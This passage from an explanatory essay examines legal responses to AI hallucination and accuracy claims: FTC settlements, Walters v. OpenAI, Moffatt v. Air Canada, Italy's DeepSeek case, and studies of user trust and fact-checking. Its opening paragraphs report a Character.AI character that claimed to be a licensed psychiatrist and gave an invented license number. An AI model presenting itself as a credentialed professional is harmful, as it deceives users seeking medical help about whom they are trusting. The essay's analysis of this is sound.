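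This avoids the main difficulty with treating hallucinations as deception, because a chatbot that claims to have a medical license misinforms the user about the service itself, in a way that would affect how much most people trust it. The state can also check the claim by looking up the license number, without a benchmark or an error rate. The claim would be false even if the character's advice were excellent.

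Responsibility for the claim is less clear. A user may have written Emilie's description, so Character.AI could argue that the user, not the company, presented the character as a doctor. That argument is weaker for the license number, because the company's model made it up during the conversation unless the character's creator supplied it. Character.AI also runs the service and could try to block characters from claiming medical licenses, a much narrower task than preventing every false statement.

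The company might also argue that people know the characters are fictional. That would be convincing for a character who claimed to be a doctor on a starship, but less so for a realistic psychiatrist character who gives a Pennsylvania license number to someone asking about their symptoms. The result could also matter for general-purpose chatbots, because an answer that includes "as a doctor, I recommend" contains a similar claim, even if the vendor never advertised the chatbot as a doctor.

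### What the settlements leave undecided

In both of its cases, the FTC alleged that the claims were false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for them when it made them. For the second allegation, the FTC doesn't need to measure how well a product works. It didn't have to establish Workado's true accuracy on marketing copy or ask a panel of lawyers to assess DoNotPay's letters. Untested claims are therefore the easiest to challenge, whether they cite a number or compare the product with a professional.

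Commissioners from both parties also supported these cases. Democrats and Republicans voted together for the DoNotPay order, and three Republicans approved the Workado order. The FTC's 2026 draft policy on ideological steering has been much more divisive. A vendor that expects a change of government to end scrutiny of unsupported performance claims is therefore taking a risk.

Workado is the more relevant precedent for large vendors, which publish many test results. Its accuracy figure was genuine but was measured on a different kind of text from what its customers submitted. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that used a score on exam questions to advertise medical advice for the public, or the accuracy of individual claims to advertise the accuracy of whole answers. The FTC would have to show that buyers took the advertisement to claim more than the test showed.

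Workado, Pieces and DoNotPay each settled on terms that apply only to themselves, and settlements are weak legal precedent. No judge decided whether "robot lawyer" was puffery, how closely a test must match customers' use, or whether Pieces's error rate was accurate. Florida's lawsuit raises the question of whether advertisements that show a chatbot doing many jobs also promise that it does them reliably, and Pennsylvania's raises the question of when a company is responsible for what its chatbot claims to be. None of the five cases concerns calibration, so they offer little guidance on what a vendor must prove before advertising that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

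## Do warnings that a model can be wrong make the marketing fair?

A general warning rarely makes misleading marketing fair. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" may help a vendor defeat a lawsuit over one false answer, but it doesn't correct an advertisement that exaggerates a model's accuracy. It also doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

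### When a disclaimer can correct a claim

Under US law, an advertiser can't make a misleading claim in large type and correct it in small type. The FTC judges the overall impression, and said in its Deception Statement that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages". Accurate text may not correct a false headline either, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Mira Murati's Twitter post announcing GPT-4 had this weakness, because it made the human-level claim but readers had to follow a link to see the qualification.

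A disclosure also has to be easy to notice and understand. The FTC tells businesses that if a disclosure is clear and conspicuous, "consumers don't have to hunt for it". The agency's 2026 draft policy on AI would apply the same principle. Sayyed, who opposes much of the draft, thinks this part follows existing law and adds that a disclosure must be proportionate to the expectations it has to correct.

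A company that attracts a customer with a deceptive claim may already have broken the law, even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. If those advertisements are misleading, a warning under the chat box may come too late.

Even a prominent, early warning has to address the false impression the marketing creates. Suppose a vendor advertises a model as 99% accurate when it is right only 90% of the time. "This model can make mistakes" is true at either rate, so a customer who reads the warning carefully can still believe the 99% figure. To correct it, the vendor would have to say that about one answer in ten is wrong. Likewise, OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" gave readers no reason to question the comparison group behind its bar exam percentile.

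### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who didn't believe the answer

The best-known court decision on AI warnings concerns defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT in May 2023 to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Riehl pasted in parts of the group's complaint and got an accurate summary. He then supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet, but after repeated requests it produced a summary, which falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group.

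Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, the court ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link, its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within an hour and a half that this answer was false.
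- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent just by releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. The court rejected this because it would make the company liable for every false answer, no matter how careful it had been. Even if he had proved negligence, Walters, as a public figure, would also have had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false.

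OpenAI's warnings counted in its favor both on what the output meant and on whether OpenAI was at fault, but the decision is weak evidence that warnings are enough. Each ground could have decided the case alone, and Riehl was an unusual reader because he had a copy of the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers rule out defamation, defamation suits over AI output have no future. The post also objects to judging fault by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set its own standard.

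A court could give the same warnings less weight as people come to trust AI more. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that users may then take answers as fact despite any disclaimer. Two newer lawsuits may test this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts them as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in US courts. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries exaggerated accusations in real documents. Readers would find such exaggeration harder to spot than an invented embezzlement, because most of the summary may be true.

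AEI (2025), a think tank, argues that the decision is good policy because it encourages vendors to warn users and to work on reducing errors. But the incentive to reduce errors is weaker than the incentive to warn. OpenAI's work on accuracy mattered to the question of fault, and a vendor that wins on the question of what its output meant never has to address fault.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a customer who relied on the answer

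In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already traveled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused a refund.

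Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given misleading information to Moffatt, who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for the overpaid fares and the rest for interest and fees.

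Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was available through a link. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another, and that Air Canada hadn't explained why they should have to double-check what the chatbot told them.

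The tribunal didn't decide whether a company can disclaim its chatbot's errors, though the decision is sometimes taken to mean that it can't. Air Canada claimed protection under contract terms that it never produced, so the tribunal had no terms to assess. The decision also describes no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

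### DeepSeek: a warning in the wrong language

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in June 2025. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*, the authority suspected an unfair commercial practice because DeepSeek didn't clearly tell users that its model could produce false information. No one had to show that a particular answer had misled anyone.

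DeepSeek showed users a notice that they were dealing with AI and that its replies were "for reference only", according to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an account by advertising lawyers. The notice was not available in Italian. People consult encyclopedias and timetables "for reference" because they expect them to be right, so the wording also told users little about the risk of errors.

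DeepSeek argued that no company knew how to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them. The authority closed the case in December 2025 after the company agreed to take these steps within 90 days:

- display a permanent banner in Italian below the text box, telling users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses", and another on the registration page
- add a further warning inside the conversation when someone asks about a sensitive subject such as law, medicine or finance
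- translate its terms and conditions into Italian
- reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to outside information

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. It did not find that DeepSeek, Mistral or NOVA AI had broken the law, and it imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The commitments bind only these companies, but they show that the authority considers a warning adequate if users can see it at all times in their own language. The cases were about missing information rather than exaggerated figures, so they don't show that such a warning would excuse a false accuracy claim.

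### Why the decisions don't conflict

OpenAI won partly because of its warnings, Air Canada lost although the right information was one click away, and DeepSeek had to improve a warning it already displayed. These results are compatible because the cases raised different legal questions.

| | Walters | Moffatt | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Did the answer defame someone? | Did a company carelessly mislead its customer? | Did consumers get enough information about the risk? |
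| Subject of the false answer | A third person | The company's own fares | None in particular |
| Did anyone rely on it? | No | Yes, to buy tickets | The authority didn't need to show this |
| Warning or correction | Repeated warnings | Link to the correct policy | A vague notice, not in Italian |
| Outcome | OpenAI won | Air Canada paid | Commitments, no finding of a violation |

An airline's chatbot might carry a clear warning that it can make errors. If the chatbot accuses a stranger of a crime and the only reader doesn't believe it, the warning helps the airline defend itself. If the chatbot promises a refund, the customer can still argue that an airline ought to know its own fares. A tribunal might find that the warning made it less reasonable for the customer to rely on the promise, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle that.

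None of the three cases concerned an advertised level of accuracy. In *Walters*, the court considered what Riehl believed about Walters, whereas an advertising case would depend on what customers believed about ChatGPT. A vendor could therefore win defamation suits because of its warnings and still lose a case over a claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations.

### How well people can tell right answers from wrong ones

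Even with a legally adequate warning, users may still misjudge how far to trust a model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that trust in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see.

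In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' ordinary style. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
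| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models contained useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but almost none of it reached readers. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

People also thought the models were more accurate than they were, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, compared with 70% on the full benchmark, so someone who expected its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy by 15 points. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

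### The effect of wording and length

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence in its answer ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

With all three models, wording strongly affected how much people trusted an answer. They trusted it less when the model wrote "I am somewhat sure" than when it wrote "I am sure", and least when it wrote "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no meaningful difference. A vendor whose model writes longer answers may therefore gain trust even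 if those answers are no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" often accompanied an answer in which the model had low confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, they kept only the cases where it happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was much closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. This is good evidence that hedges help when they fit the answer, but it is a simulation, because nobody in the study used a model that consistently hedged in the right places.

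Better judgment also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. An accurate warning is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

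### Standing warnings and warnings about particular answers

The experiments tested wording that varied from one answer to the next, whereas OpenAI's line under the text box and DeepSeek's banner are the same for every answer. A standing warning can lower people's trust to the right average level, but it can't help them pick out the errors. If a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20, the warning doesn't help the user choose which 20 to check.

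| | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning, user picks 20 at random | 20 | 2 on average | 8 |
| Standing warning, user checks everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Warnings on 20 answers, 7 of them wrong | 20 | 7 | 3 |

The warnings in the last row have an AUROC of about 0.78, roughly the same as GPT-4o mini's internal confidence in the trivia experiment. An imperfect model could therefore give warnings this good if they reflected its internal confidence.

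Current models often give wrong answers without a warning. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, most wrong answers came without a hedge. Selective warnings also carry a risk, because users may assume an answer without one is safe to rely on. In the example, three of the 80 unmarked answers are still wrong.

DeepSeek's extra banner for legal, medical and financial questions falls between the two designs. It appears where an error could do the most harm, but it can't help a patient tell a correct medical answer from an incorrect one.

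### Do 91% of users never check the facts?

Sayyed traces the FTC's claim that consumers rarely check AI output to a *Forbes* article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". The underlying research, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), did not measure what share of users check facts.

Anthropic analyzed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. An AI model marked which of 11 behaviors each conversation showed, including checking facts. The 91% without a fact check is therefore a share of conversations, not people. If 100 people each had ten conversations and checked a fact in one of them, 90% of the conversations would contain no check, even though every person had checked a fact.

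The analysis could also detect only checks that were visible in the chat. If someone searched the web, ran the code or asked a colleague, the conversation would count as unchecked. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its later survey, *How people check Claude's work*, suggests that much of the checking happens outside the chat. In it, 129 participants in Anthropic's training program said that checking usually meant comparing the answer with something external, though people who take a course on using AI are probably more careful than most. Some conversations, such as a request for a birthday poem, also contain nothing to check.

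The sample is also biased in the other direction. It left out quick single exchanges, and Anthropic thinks its users were probably early adopters who were comfortable with AI. The general public may check answers less often. The 91% therefore can't show how often consumers accept false answers, and the FTC would need better evidence in a case about accuracy.

Visible fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app than in other conversations. If 9% of all conversations included a check, the rates were about 5.8% and 9.5%. People may trust work that looks finished, as they trusted longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. They may also have tested the app or reread the document outside the conversation.

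### What warnings cost

Many users already know that AI makes mistakes. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and they worried more about errors than about AI replacing them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. A standing warning adds little to what these users know, and repetition is likely to make it easier to ignore. Someone who asks ten questions a day sees the warning 3,650 times a year, and if 2% of the answers are wrong, the answer is correct 3,577 of those times.

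More accurate models could make this worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. Hedges that vary with the answer should hold people's attention better. But participants in the experiments saw only 40 questions each, so the results can't show whether the effect would last for months.

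A warning that people take seriously can make them reject good answers. If a model is right 95% of the time and a worried user ignores one answer in ten at random, the user discards 19 right answers for every wrong one. That could be dangerous if a discarded answer was correct advice to go to a hospital.

Warnings also shift the work of checking from the vendor to its customers. When Riehl used ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms made users responsible for verifying its output before they published it. That is reasonable for a journalist, who has to check sources anyway, but less reasonable for a patient who turns to a chatbot because they can't judge their symptoms. The people who most need to verify an answer are often the least able to. In Anthropic's survey, lack of expertise was the biggest barrier to checking Claude's work.

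The time users spend checking also adds up. If a million people each spend two minutes checking one answer, that is about 33,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work for one person. A vendor can't do all of this checking, because it often doesn't know what a user already knows or plans to do with the answer. But it can do some, for example with the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which removed many wrong answers but also some right ones. A vendor that leaves out such a check and tells customers to verify everything has chosen to let them find errors its own software could have caught.
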